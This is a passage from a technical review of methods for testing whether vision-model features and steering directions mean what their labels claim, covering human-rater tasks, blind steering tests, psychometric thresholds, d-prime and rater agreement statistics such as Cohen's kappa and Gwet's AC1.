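However, the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Simple subtraction ignores the fact that a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. The usual correction for guessing divides by that room:

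$$\frac{83 - 60.0}{100 - 60.0} \approx 0.575 \qquad \frac{80 - 53.6}{100 - 53.6} \approx 0.569$$

The two models perform equally on this measure, so the control experiment is better evidence that the original ranking was unfounded than that the opposite ranking is true.

Measuring a baseline also increases the number of participants needed to test a single feature. Suppose that 24 of 30 people choose correctly in the two-image task for the "rust" feature, compared with 18 of 30 in a control group that does not see the informative images. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its 95% margin of error is about 23 points, so the explanation may not have helped. With 100 people in each group and the same percentages, the margin would be about 12 points and the difference would be clear.

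### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-image choice with two tasks that participants can't solve by ruling out a wrong option. They tested SAE features from six vision transformers, a common type of image network. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned to classify labelled photographs. The other four were general-purpose *foundation models*. CLIP and SigLIP learn from captioned images, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone.

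To choose comparable features, the researchers took 559 photographs of different kinds of things and picked the three features that mattered most to each model's classification of each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 distinct features per model. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, each with a heatmap showing where it was active.

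In the *localizability* task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The researchers compared the click with a heatmap of that photograph, made with a method called RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the activity changes. They converted the value at the click into a percentile $p$, the share of the heatmap's pixels with lower values. They then rescaled it around $p_\mu$, the percentile of the heatmap's mean value:

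$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a spot with average activity scores 0.5, and a click on the most active spot scores 1. If the "rust" feature is active on one small hinge, so that 90 per cent of the pixels have below-average activity, a click on a pixel at the 95th percentile of activity scores 0.75. If the activity were spread out, with half the pixels below average, a click at the same percentile would score 0.95.

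Colin and colleagues call this score chance-anchored, but random clicking would not generally score 0.5. A click on a random pixel has an expected score of $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.50 for the spread-out feature and only 0.30 for the hinge. The scale therefore penalizes features with concentrated activity. Even without the explanation, many people would click on the main object rather than at random, which may often be right because the researchers chose features that mattered for classifying the photograph. The study did not include a control group clicking without the explanation, which would have measured how much this helps.

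In the *semanticity* task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways. *Plausibility* is the average CLIP similarity between the description and small crops around the feature's most active spot in each of the nine photographs. Mismatched descriptions and images score about 0.19. *Agreement* is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, computed from a language model's vector for each description.

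People can agree on a description that is wrong. If the "rust" feature actually responds to weathered metal, everyone may still write "rust". The same caution applies to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which measured how similar descriptions of 100 SAE features were to one another. Four people and two AI models wrote the descriptions without knowing which method had produced the images.

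About 440 people took part in the two tasks. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed checks on practice trials, attention and time taken. The table gives the median scores for localizability (as a percentage), plausibility and agreement, and the average confidence.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
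| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, the classifier closest in size to the foundation models, scored higher than all four of them on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Models whose features were active in small, confined regions also scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between this property and localizability. Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs on visual tasks, but this is harder to accept because they tested only six models. For example, the correlation between segmentation performance and plausibility was −0.77, which is large but not statistically significant with so few data points.

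Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings but came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. In the 2023 two-image study, however, more confident answers were more often correct for almost every model when the references were photographs, but for two models at most when they were synthetic. Reviewers' ratings of how good a label seems, such as those in Daujotas's project, therefore need checking against predictions of the feature's response.

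### Using models to score people

Neither task compares people's answers directly with the feature. The answers are judged partly against a heatmap that estimates where the feature is active and a plausibility score from the CLIP model.

Colin and colleagues checked the heatmaps by scoring the same clicks against a different method, HSIC. Every score fell by 6 to 14 points. They report that the models stayed in broadly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between the two sets of scores, but with six models this is not statistically significant ($p = 0.11$). ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4 and its lead over CLIP from 6.3 to 1.6. ViT-S dropped from second to fourth. The finding that DINOv2 and SigLIP have less interpretable features than ViT-B holds up well on this check, but the same finding for DINOv3 and CLIP depends heavily on the choice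 of heatmap.

The version of CLIP that scored the descriptions was also one of the six models under test, so its scores could have been biased towards descriptions of its own features. The researchers therefore rescored all 4,470 descriptions with six other models that match images to text. The new scores had correlations of between 0.70 and 0.91 with the originals. The two classifiers always took the top two places and SigLIP always came last, even when SigLIP did the scoring. CLIP's rank depended more on the scorer. It was the best of the foundation models under the original scorer and three close relatives, but it roughly tied with the two DINO models under SigLIP and its successor, and fell below both under BLIP. Changing the size of the crops made little difference.

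These checks make it unlikely that the main result comes from a quirk of one scorer. They can't rule out errors that all the scorers share, since they all learned from captioned images. Colin and colleagues say that there is currently no reliable way to test a free description directly against the model it describes. The synthetic activation score that Ferrando and colleagues used comes fairly close to such a test. It depends on an image generator, but the final measurement comes from the model under study.

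The design also suits comparisons between models better than claims about one feature. In a pilot, Colin and colleagues found that they could estimate a model's average better by testing more features than by testing each feature repeatedly. They therefore collected only one to three clicks per feature on average, which is far too few to establish whether people understand the "rust" feature.

### Automated stand-ins for participants

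Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Several groups have therefore tried to replace the participants with a measure of image similarity.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, automated the two-image task with a program that picks whichever new image is closer, as measured by LPIPS, to any one of the nine strongly activating images. They compared its choices with those of the participants in the 2023 study. Agreement reached an AUROC of 0.71 on early layers of ResNet-50, where 0.5 is chance, and was weaker on later layers. LPIPS may capture the textures and colours that matter in early layers but miss the more abstract similarities that matter in later ones.

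A more successful version is the *Machine Interpretability Score*, from Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. It uses DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a new image $q$ and a set of reference images $E$. The plus and minus signs mark strongly and weakly activating images. The probability of a correct choice is then

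$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. The only adjustable number, $\alpha$, came from fitting the scores to human results on 5 per cent of the units.

The scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units. With about 30 responses per unit, noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. To check whether the score could predict new results, the researchers selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with a correlation of 0.85. This is strong evidence that the score can stand in for people on this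 task. The researchers then applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models.

But the score reproduces human results that include the effect of elimination. If the strongly activating images carry no information, they are about equally similar to both new images, and the terms with $E^+$ cancel. The remaining difference, $s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)$, measures how much more the wrong image resembles the weakly activating ones than the correct image does. The formula therefore rewards the same shortcut that Colin and colleagues found in people. A high correlation with human accuracy cannot reveal this error, because both measures share it.

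Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, do without weakly activating references. Their *MonoSemanticity score* measures how similar a feature's active images are to one another:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's activity on image $n$, rescaled from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ as measured by a separate image model. Pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature get the most weight.

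To check the score, 71 participants compared the images for two features and chose the set that was more focused on a single concept. The study had 1,000 questions, each decided by a majority vote of three answers. The majority answer matched the score 82.8 per cent of the time, assuming that all differences in score between 0 and 0.9 are equally common. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was only 56.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The score can therefore separate a focused feature from an unfocused one, but it can't reliably rank two features of similar quality.

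It also says nothing about the label, because a feature with very similar top images can still have the wrong name.

### Why prediction does not establish control

All of these tests concern the detection claim. Even the occlusion task, which is about causes, changes the image and measures the unit's response, whereas steering changes the feature.

Even if people learn to click on every rusty hinge that activates the "rust" feature, steering with the feature could still have no visible effect. To test whether it controls rust in generated images, researchers have to show people the steered images.

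## Blind tests of what steering does to an image

A good test of a control claim hides from raters which answer would support the claim, and it has a fair chance of exposing a wrong label. The quickest test is to show someone an image before and after steering, tell them that the feature stands for rust, and ask whether the steering worked. This test is weaker because a person who is looking for rust can find it in almost any brown patch.

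### The label as a source of bias

*Label bias* is error caused by a feature's label. It can arise when researchers name the feature, or later, when an evaluator who knows the name sees what it suggests. Research on image classifiers provides evidence of how readily people accept what they are shown. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one task, participants saw a photograph, a classifier's prediction and an explanation, such as a heatmap of the regions that mattered to the prediction. They then judged whether the prediction was correct.

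| Explanation method | Photographs | Correct predictions accepted | Incorrect predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM | General | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | General | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants accepted more than half of the incorrect predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They had no comparison group without explanations, so some of this acceptance may reflect a general tendency to say yes. An experimenter who asked only about correct predictions would have concluded that the explanations were convincing.

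In a second task, participants would have found it harder to score well just by agreeing. They saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation but without the class name, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. For bird photographs that the classifier had got right, participants' accuracy ranged from 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree to 71.2 per cent with GradCAM. For photographs that the classifier had got wrong, their accuracy with GradCAM was only 26.4 per cent.

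Expectations can even reverse a comparison between two methods. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, asked people to predict how models would answer questions about a text. With an accurate model, people did slightly better with an explanation method called integrated gradients (84 per cent correct) than with plain gradients (79 per cent). With a model trained to follow an odd rule, common sense no longer helped, and people did better with plain gradients (69 per cent) than with integrated gradients (58 per cent). A test of the "rust" feature should therefore include scenes where nobody expects rust, such as a new bicycle in a shop window.

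### Building the test

The test starts from matched pairs, which rule out differences due to the random seed. Software then places the steered image on the left or right at random, because a rater who tends to favour one side would otherwise raise or lower the score. Nothing on the screen should reveal which image is steered. In a comparison of image-generation methods, *PreviewDiff* (2026) hid the methods' names from its nine raters and did not tell them the evaluation's goals.

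Raters may still work out which image is steered, because steering can leave blur or strange colours. They might then choose the odd-looking image whenever the question mentions rust. Researchers can control for this by asking "which image shows less rust?" in a random half of the trials, so that a rater who always picks the odd-looking image is right only half the time.

The test also needs several steering strengths, including zero, shown in random order so that improvement with practice isn't mistaken for an effect of strength. If the generator gives the same output for the same seed, both images in a zero-strength pair are identical, and raters should choose each about equally often. A clear preference for the image labeled as steered means that raters can identify it by something other than steering, such as a different file format.

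The test should use new prompts, because if researchers use the same ones to find the feature, set its strength and test it, they may have picked a feature that happens to work on those prompts. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, measured how well directions carry over to new images in BigGAN, an older type of image generator. They showed participants an original image and four edited versions, and asked which edit matched a given word. The other three edits came from directions for other words. With new images of the same type of scene, participants were right 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. When the researchers took a direction found in one type of scene, such as kitchens, and used it in another, such as lakes, accuracy fell to 39 per cent. Part of the fall is unavoidable, since kitchen appliances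 don't belong in a lake, but a "rust" feature tested only on gates may still do much worse on ships.

*ESSI* (2026) argues that a good feature for a named concept should not only add the concept to images but also remove it from images that would otherwise contain it. For example, subtracting the "rust" direction from an image of a corroded gate should leave clean metal. A feature that only adds brown texture would probably fail this test.

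### Choosing control directions

The test must also include pairs steered along control directions, to show that this particular direction was needed. These pairs should be mixed in with the others, and raters should answer the same question about rust for all of them.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares three kinds of control direction in language models:

- *Matched for size*: a random direction of the same length, which tests whether any push of that size would do.
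- *Shuffled labels*: a direction built from the same examples by the same procedure, but with the examples' labels mixed up, which tests whether the procedure itself produces the effect.
- *Matched for disruption*: a control direction that changes the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does.

The real directions shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144), while all three controls stayed near zero. However, each comparison used only 20 random directions, so the paper treats comparisons with the extremes of the controls as descriptive. A useless feature would beat all 20 by chance about once in 21 tries.

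Shuffling labels works for directions that researchers build from contrasting examples, but an SAE feature has no such examples. The other two controls carry over to image generators. A random direction of matched size is easy to use but may be too lenient a control, because it can leave the image almost unchanged at a strength where the feature visibly alters it. Raters might then choose the feature's image more often just because it changed more. Researchers can instead increase the control's strength until it changes the image as much as the feature does, according to a measure such as DreamSim. A related feature, such as one for brown paint, is an even stricter control.

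A feature's effect is measured by its difference from the control. If raters choose the steered image as the rustier one in 76 of 100 pairs for the "rust" feature and 70 of 100 for a control matched for disruption, the difference is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 12. The test would then not have shown that the feature affects rust more than general disruption does.

A placebo serves the same purpose in studies of explanations. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) gave one group of participants a heatmap showing only which parts of the photograph stood out, with no information about the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's answers about as well as people with no heatmap. On photographs of huskies and wolves, the best real method raised accuracy by about a third, so the gain didn't come just from having a heatmap. Each condition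 had different participants, because people who have already seen the images can learn from them.

### Three ways of asking

Suppose the test is blind and has good controls. What it can establish still depends on what the raters are asked.

The question **"Which image shows more rust?"** is the most sensitive, because raters know what to look for. If they choose the steered image more often than they do with control directions, the feature makes pictures look rustier. But the label "rust" may still be wrong, because a feature that makes everything look old would also pass, and one that covers surfaces in brown dirt might too.

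**"Which of these labels fits the change?"** The rater sees two images, marked first and second, and chooses what the second has more of, say rust, brown paint, dirt or evening light. The last three are foil labels. They need to be similar to the claimed label, because raters can eliminate obviously wrong options without knowing what the feature does, as they did with the weakly activating images in the two-image task. With a "none of these" option, raters don't have to choose "rust" when nothing fits, but the chance of a lucky guess is no longer exactly 25 per cent. Control directions matter here too, because raters may choose "rust" for any image that has become browner.

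If people choose "rust" most often, it describes the change better than the other labels offered, but a label that wasn't on the list might describe it better still. The experiment by Schwettmann and colleagues reverses this design by offering one word and four edits. It tests whether people can tell a direction from three others, but not whether another word would describe it better. Its results also show that an average can hide large differences between words. Averaged over the most frequent words, accuracy was 79 per cent for attributes such as colours, 64 per cent for objects and 47 per cent for geometry such as size and angle. In kitchens, all 15 answers for "brown" were correct, but only two of the 15 for "wall" were.

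Raters who are asked **"What changed?"** without being given a label can't be led by one, and they may describe the change better than the researchers did. *StylEx*, the system in *Explaining in Style* (2021), finds image attributes that affect a classifier's decision. In a study of the system, people watched four animations of one attribute changing and described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for one attribute, and all but one of the attributes had a word that appeared in every description.

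Another part of that study used no verbal descriptions. Participants saw two animations of the same attribute, then chose which of two new animations showed it again. They were right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the type of image, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that each attribute produces a recognisable change, but it doesn't establish what that change should be called.

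Agreement between free descriptions is weaker evidence than it seems. Schwettmann and colleagues collected ten descriptions for each of 600 directions they had chosen to make limited, recognisable changes, and for each of 600 random directions. The descriptions' similarity in meaning scored 0.393 for the chosen directions and 0.375 for the random ones. Random directions also change the image, and people looking at the same two images tend to report the same things. The descriptions support the label "rust" only if that word or a synonym keeps appearing across different prompts and seeds, and appears much less often for control directions. Someone must also decide whether "corroded" and "weathered" count as synonyms, preferably before seeing which descriptions belong to which direction.

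Free description is the least sensitive of the three methods, because raters mention what is most striking and may leave out a little rust on a hinge. The methods therefore work best together, with different raters for each. Free descriptions come first and suggest the foil labels, and the direct question then measures how strong the effect is.

### The concept-rate protocol

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used many of these safeguards. They steered three models that generate both text and images with shared weights, to test whether a direction found in text could also steer images, and vice versa. Each direction ran between two *poles* of a concept, such as sad and happy or clean and dirty. They computed it by taking the difference in activations between two inputs that differed only in the pole, and averaging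 this over 100 such pairs.

They then generated outputs from 20 new, neutral prompts per concept, at five strengths on each side of zero. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged the steered and unsteered outputs, which it saw in random order without being told which was which. They asked it which output showed more of one pole, chosen at random. When that pole was the opposite of the one steered towards, the correct answer was the unsteered output. They told the judge to answer "Tie" unless the difference was obvious at a glance.

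A correct choice scores 1, and a wrong choice or a tie scores 0. The *concept rate* at strength $\alpha$ is the average over the 20 prompts:

$$\text{CR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{p=1}^{20} J_{p,\alpha}$$

Zeng and colleagues summarise the results across all strengths as the area under the curve of concept rate against strength, scaled so that 1 means the judge found the concept in every output at every strength. In the model UniAR, directions found in images scored 0.83 on average when used to steer images through the middle layers. The averages for the other two models were 0.44 and 0.43. Directions found in text had 84 per cent as much effect on UniAR's images as those found in images.

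The concept rates come from the judge. To check the judge, the researchers also had people review 320 separate pairs in the same blind format, with three reviews per pair. Half were pairs of texts, and the other 160 were pairs of images, 20 per concept. The judge's answers had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.62 with the majority of reviewers.

Scoring ties as zero makes a concept rate hard to interpret by itself. Suppose that steering has no effect on the concept, and that the judge answers "Tie" in a share $t$ of cases and guesses in the rest. The expected concept rate is then

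$$\text{CR}_{\text{no effect}} = \frac{1-t}{2}$$

A useless direction has a concept rate of 0.50 if the judge never declares a tie, but only 0.10 if the judge declares a tie 80 per cent of the time. A concept rate of 0.40 could therefore reflect a clear effect (40 per cent correct, none wrong, 60 per cent ties) or no effect (40 per cent correct, 40 per cent wrong, 20 per cent ties).

The share of ties depends on the question and the raters. *HyperTransport* (2026) let people answer that both images showed a concept equally well or that neither did, and 150 of 285 answers were ties. *PreviewDiff* removed the tie option because raters would have used it too often. Researchers who keep the option can report correct answers, wrong answers and ties separately. If there is no effect, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones should be about zero, however many ties there are.

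In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the baseline was probably low, at least for some concepts. The text-derived direction for left and right recovered only 7 per cent of the image-derived direction's score when they used it to steer UniAR's images through the middle layers. Its own score was therefore at most 0.07, so the judge rarely guessed. The baseline could be higher for other concepts, because a damaged image may look dirty or chaotic without looking further to the left. Each concept therefore needs its own control directions. Their reported comparisons with random directions are on text outputs.

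Another weakness is that the question names the concept. If the direction for clean and dirty actually made things look new or old, the judge would probably still find the dirtier image, and the concept rate would be high. Zeng and colleagues noticed such changes when they looked at images themselves. One direction, built from English sentences and their French translations, gave buildings mansard roofs and turned writing into French-looking nonsense, as one might expect, but it also made people look more feminine. A judge asked only which image looked more French would not have reported that.

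### Thresholds and visibility

Plotting correct choices against steering strength gives a *psychometric function*, the standard way to describe how a person's performance depends on the strength of a stimulus. *Learning to Observe* (2019) gives a common form, written here for steering strength:

$$\Psi(\alpha) = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,F(\alpha)$$

The guess rate $\gamma$ is 0.5 when there are two images to choose from. $F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, with one parameter that sets where it rises and another that sets how steeply. The *threshold* is the strength at which $\Psi$ reaches a chosen level, usually 75 per cent correct, which is halfway between guessing and perfect performance.

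*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) measured how strong a distortion must be for people to detect it. Participants saw a photograph and a copy with a fixed pattern added at strength $\alpha$, and chose the more distorted one. Each pattern had 120 trials, and a standard procedure set the strength for each trial. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers to find the strength at which participants were right 75 per cent of the time. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) instead used 20 fixed levels of distortion. Five observers each judged every level 15 times, for 1,500 choices in total. Both studies altered the image itself. To adapt the method to steering, researchers would add the direction to the model's activations and ask participants which image shows more rust.

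A second threshold is worth measuring by giving people an unaltered copy of the original for reference and asking "which image has been altered?" If people can see an alteration at a strength of 0.05 but don't see more rust until 0.15, the first visible change is something other than rust.

Percentages from different tasks are hard to compare, because guessing is easier with two options than with four. Signal detection theory provides a common measure, $d'$ ("d-prime"). It assumes that each image gives the viewer an impression of rustiness that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and that steering raises the average impression by $d'$. The viewer picks the image that seems rustier. The difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the proportion correct is $P = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If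 $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, then

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;z(P)$$

Suppose raters choose correctly in 76 per cent of the 100 "rust" pairs at the highest strength. Since $z(0.76)$ is about 0.706, $d' = \sqrt{2} \times 0.706$, or about 1.0. Steering has therefore raised the impression of rust by about one standard deviation. With 100 independent answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for $d'$ is roughly 0.6 to 1.4. Accuracy at the highest strength is only just above the 75 per cent threshold, so the rust would probably be hard to see at the lower strengths.

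On the same assumptions, a viewer with a $d'$ of 1 would choose correctly among four images only about 55 per cent of the time. The 66 per cent that Schwettmann and colleagues found with four images therefore corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.4, which is higher than the $d'$ of about 1 implied by 76 per cent with two images.

The measure also works for yes-or-no questions, where $d'$ is $z$ of the acceptance rate for true cases minus $z$ of the acceptance rate for false ones. For the bird photographs in *HIVE*, the average rates give a $d'$ of about 0.15 for GradCAM and 0.53 for ProtoPNet. People accepted 72 or 73 per cent of correct predictions with either method, but they accepted fewer incorrect ones with ProtoPNet, so they were better at telling the two apart.

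### Measuring how much rust people see

A threshold shows when an effect becomes visible, but not whether twice the strength looks like twice the rust. *Difference scaling* addresses this by asking people to compare differences. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) describes the standard version, in which an observer sees two pairs of images and says which pair differs more. If $\psi_i$ is the perceived amount of rust in image $i$, the question is whether

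$$|\psi_i - \psi_j| > |\psi_k - \psi_l|$$

The researchers then find the values of $\psi$ that make the observed answers most likely. A feature that acts like a switch would produce one large step in $\psi$ between neighbouring strengths. But the method assumes that the perceived amount never falls as the strength increases, so it isn't suitable for detecting a feature whose effect reverses.

Few studies have measured thresholds or perceptual scales for edits along a model's internal directions, and the closest ones don't concern labelled features. In *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion*, Pettini, Bogler and colleagues (2024) made ten versions of each of 108 scenes by moving gradually between two starting noise patterns. They placed the versions on a perceptual scale using judgements from 1,113 people about which of two versions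 was more similar to a third. They kept the prompt fixed so that the images would vary in appearance but not in meaning, whereas a test of "rust" needs the meaning to vary.

*UniSlider* (2026) aims to make image-editing sliders change the picture by equal perceived amounts. In a user study with 15 scenes, people saw an original and two edits and chose the edit that had changed the image more. DreamSim and a newer measure, TPIPS, matched their answers best. But the question covered any kind of change, so a gate moving to the left counts as much as a gate rusting. Schwettmann and colleagues noted in 2021 that steps of the same size along different directions may not look equally large, and they left the measurement to future work.

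### Choosing the strength after seeing the results

Keeping the best of several strengths for each image, as Xu and colleagues did, can make even a useless feature look successful. Suppose that the "rust" feature has no effect on rust and that a rater guesses independently at each of the five strengths. The probability that the rater picks the steered image at least once is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 0.97$$

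If success requires two raters to pick the steered image at the same strength, the probability of succeeding by guessing alone is still $1 - (3/4)^5$, or about 76 per cent. The example with a $d'$ of 1 gave the same percentage.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing a single strength on separate prompts and keeping it fixed for the test, as *How Far Can You Steer?* did. *ESSI* sets the strength with a classifier, without generating any images during the search. Researchers can also report the results at every strength, or average over them as Zeng and colleagues did with the area under the curve. That average still depends on the range of strengths, and Zeng and colleagues extended each range just past the point where outputs began to break down.

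Some users of an image generator try several strengths and keep the picture they like best. A feature that works at a different strength for each image may be good enough for them. Researchers can test this weaker claim too, as long as they choose the best strength for the control directions in the same way.

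## Measuring agreement between raters

If two people independently judge the same steered images and give the same answers, the result doesn't depend on who was asked. Statisticians call this *reliability*. Raters can still agree on a wrong answer if they share a mistaken expectation, so agreement can't replace blinding and foil labels. Whether the answers are correct is a matter of *validity*. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, note that validity is often hard to assess for image quality because there is no reference standard.

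### Percentage agreement, kappa and AC1

This example uses a new set of hypothetical answers for the 100 "rust" pairs. Two raters see each pair in random order and say which image shows clearly more rust, or that there is no clear difference. The researchers record "yes" when a rater picks the steered image and "no" otherwise.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
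| Rater A: no | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of pairs on which the raters gave the same answer:

$$p_o = \frac{80 + 5}{100} = 0.85$$

Raters who never looked at the images could also agree often, as long as both nearly always said yes. *Chance-corrected agreement* is agreement beyond what the raters' answer rates alone would produce. The most common measure of it for two raters is *Cohen's kappa*:

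$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same rate of "yes" but answered independently of the other. Rater A says yes 88 per cent of the time and rater B 87 per cent, so

$$p_e = 0.88 \times 0.87 + 0.12 \times 0.13 = 0.7656 + 0.0156 = 0.7812$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.7812}{1 - 0.7812} = \frac{0.0688}{0.2188} \approx 0.31$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than independent answers would give.

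*Gwet's AC1*, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form but a different $p_e$. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain the reasoning behind it. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and toss a fair coin for others. Nobody knows how many items involve a coin toss, so Gwet estimates the share from how evenly the answers split, as $4\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average rate of "yes". Raters would agree by luck on half of those items, which gives $p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$. For the "rust" pairs:

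$$\pi = \frac{0.88 + 0.87}{2} = 0.875$$

$$p_e = 2 \times 0.875 \times 0.125 \approx 0.219$$

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.85 - 0.219}{1 - 0.219} \approx 0.81$$

### Why kappa and AC1 diverge

The two coefficients are equal when both raters say yes to half the items. As answers become more lopsided, kappa's $p_e$ rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. With agreement fixed at 85 per cent, kappa therefore falls and AC1 rises.

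Kappa can be low even in a successful experiment. If steering nearly always adds rust, good raters will nearly always say yes, and the formula counts most of their agreement as chance. Kappa then also depends on very few pairs. If the raters had both said no to two pairs instead of five, and both said yes to 83, they would still have agreed on 85 per cent, but kappa would have been 0.13. If they had both said no to eight and yes to 77, it would have been 0.43.

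Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, give a real example in which three evaluators classified 57 medical trials. All three gave the same answer for 84 per cent of trials when judging whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, yet kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. On trial quality, where the answers split roughly 60 to 40, the two coefficients were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.75. Zec and colleagues conclude that AC1 might always be appropriate.

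However, one evaluator answered "community" for four trials, another for six and the third for none. The agreement figure implies that the first two agreed on only one of those trials. So AC1 was 0.88 even though the evaluators hardly agreed on which trials had randomised communities.

Vach and Gerke make this objection in general terms. AC1's $p_e$ equals the rate at which two independent raters who say yes equally often would *disagree*, and they consider this a strange thing to subtract from agreement. If both raters say yes to 90 per cent of items, they must agree on at least 80 per cent. At that minimum, AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. If the two "rust" raters had ignored the images and said yes at random 88 and 87 per cent of the time, their expected AC1 would have been about 0.72, which makes the observed 0.81 much less impressive.

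The table of counts is more informative here than either coefficient. Of the raters' 175 "yes" answers, 160 (91 per cent) matched the other rater's answer, compared with only 10 of their 25 "no" answers (40 per cent). They agree that steering usually adds rust, but often disagree about where it fails. The table can't show whether they say "yes" too readily, because it contains no pairs for which "no" is the expected answer.

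### Adding zero-strength and control pairs

Suppose the researchers mix in 100 more pairs, half at zero strength and half steered along control directions. Both raters say no to 80 of these and yes to 5. Rater A alone says yes to 7 and rater B alone to 8. This is the first table with "yes" and "no" swapped. For all 200 pairs together, the counts are:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
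| Rater A: yes | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Rater A: no | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Agreement is still 85 per cent, but each rater now says yes half the time, so $p_e$ is 0.5 for both coefficients:

$$\kappa = \text{AC1} = \frac{0.85 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.70$$

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* points out that kappa tends to be higher when raters use all the categories about equally often.

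The combined kappa is higher, at 0.70, mostly because both raters say yes to steered pairs and no to the others. Within each half of the data, kappa is still 0.31, so the higher value doesn't mean that the raters have become better at judging steered pairs. The 0.70 is relevant to a control claim, which says that steering makes this difference, but it would be misleading as evidence that raters agree on *which* prompts the feature works for. Researchers can also raise kappa by adding pairs that are very easy to judge, such as identical images, so they need to report the table for each kind of pair as well as the combined kappa.

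### How agreement varies with the attribute

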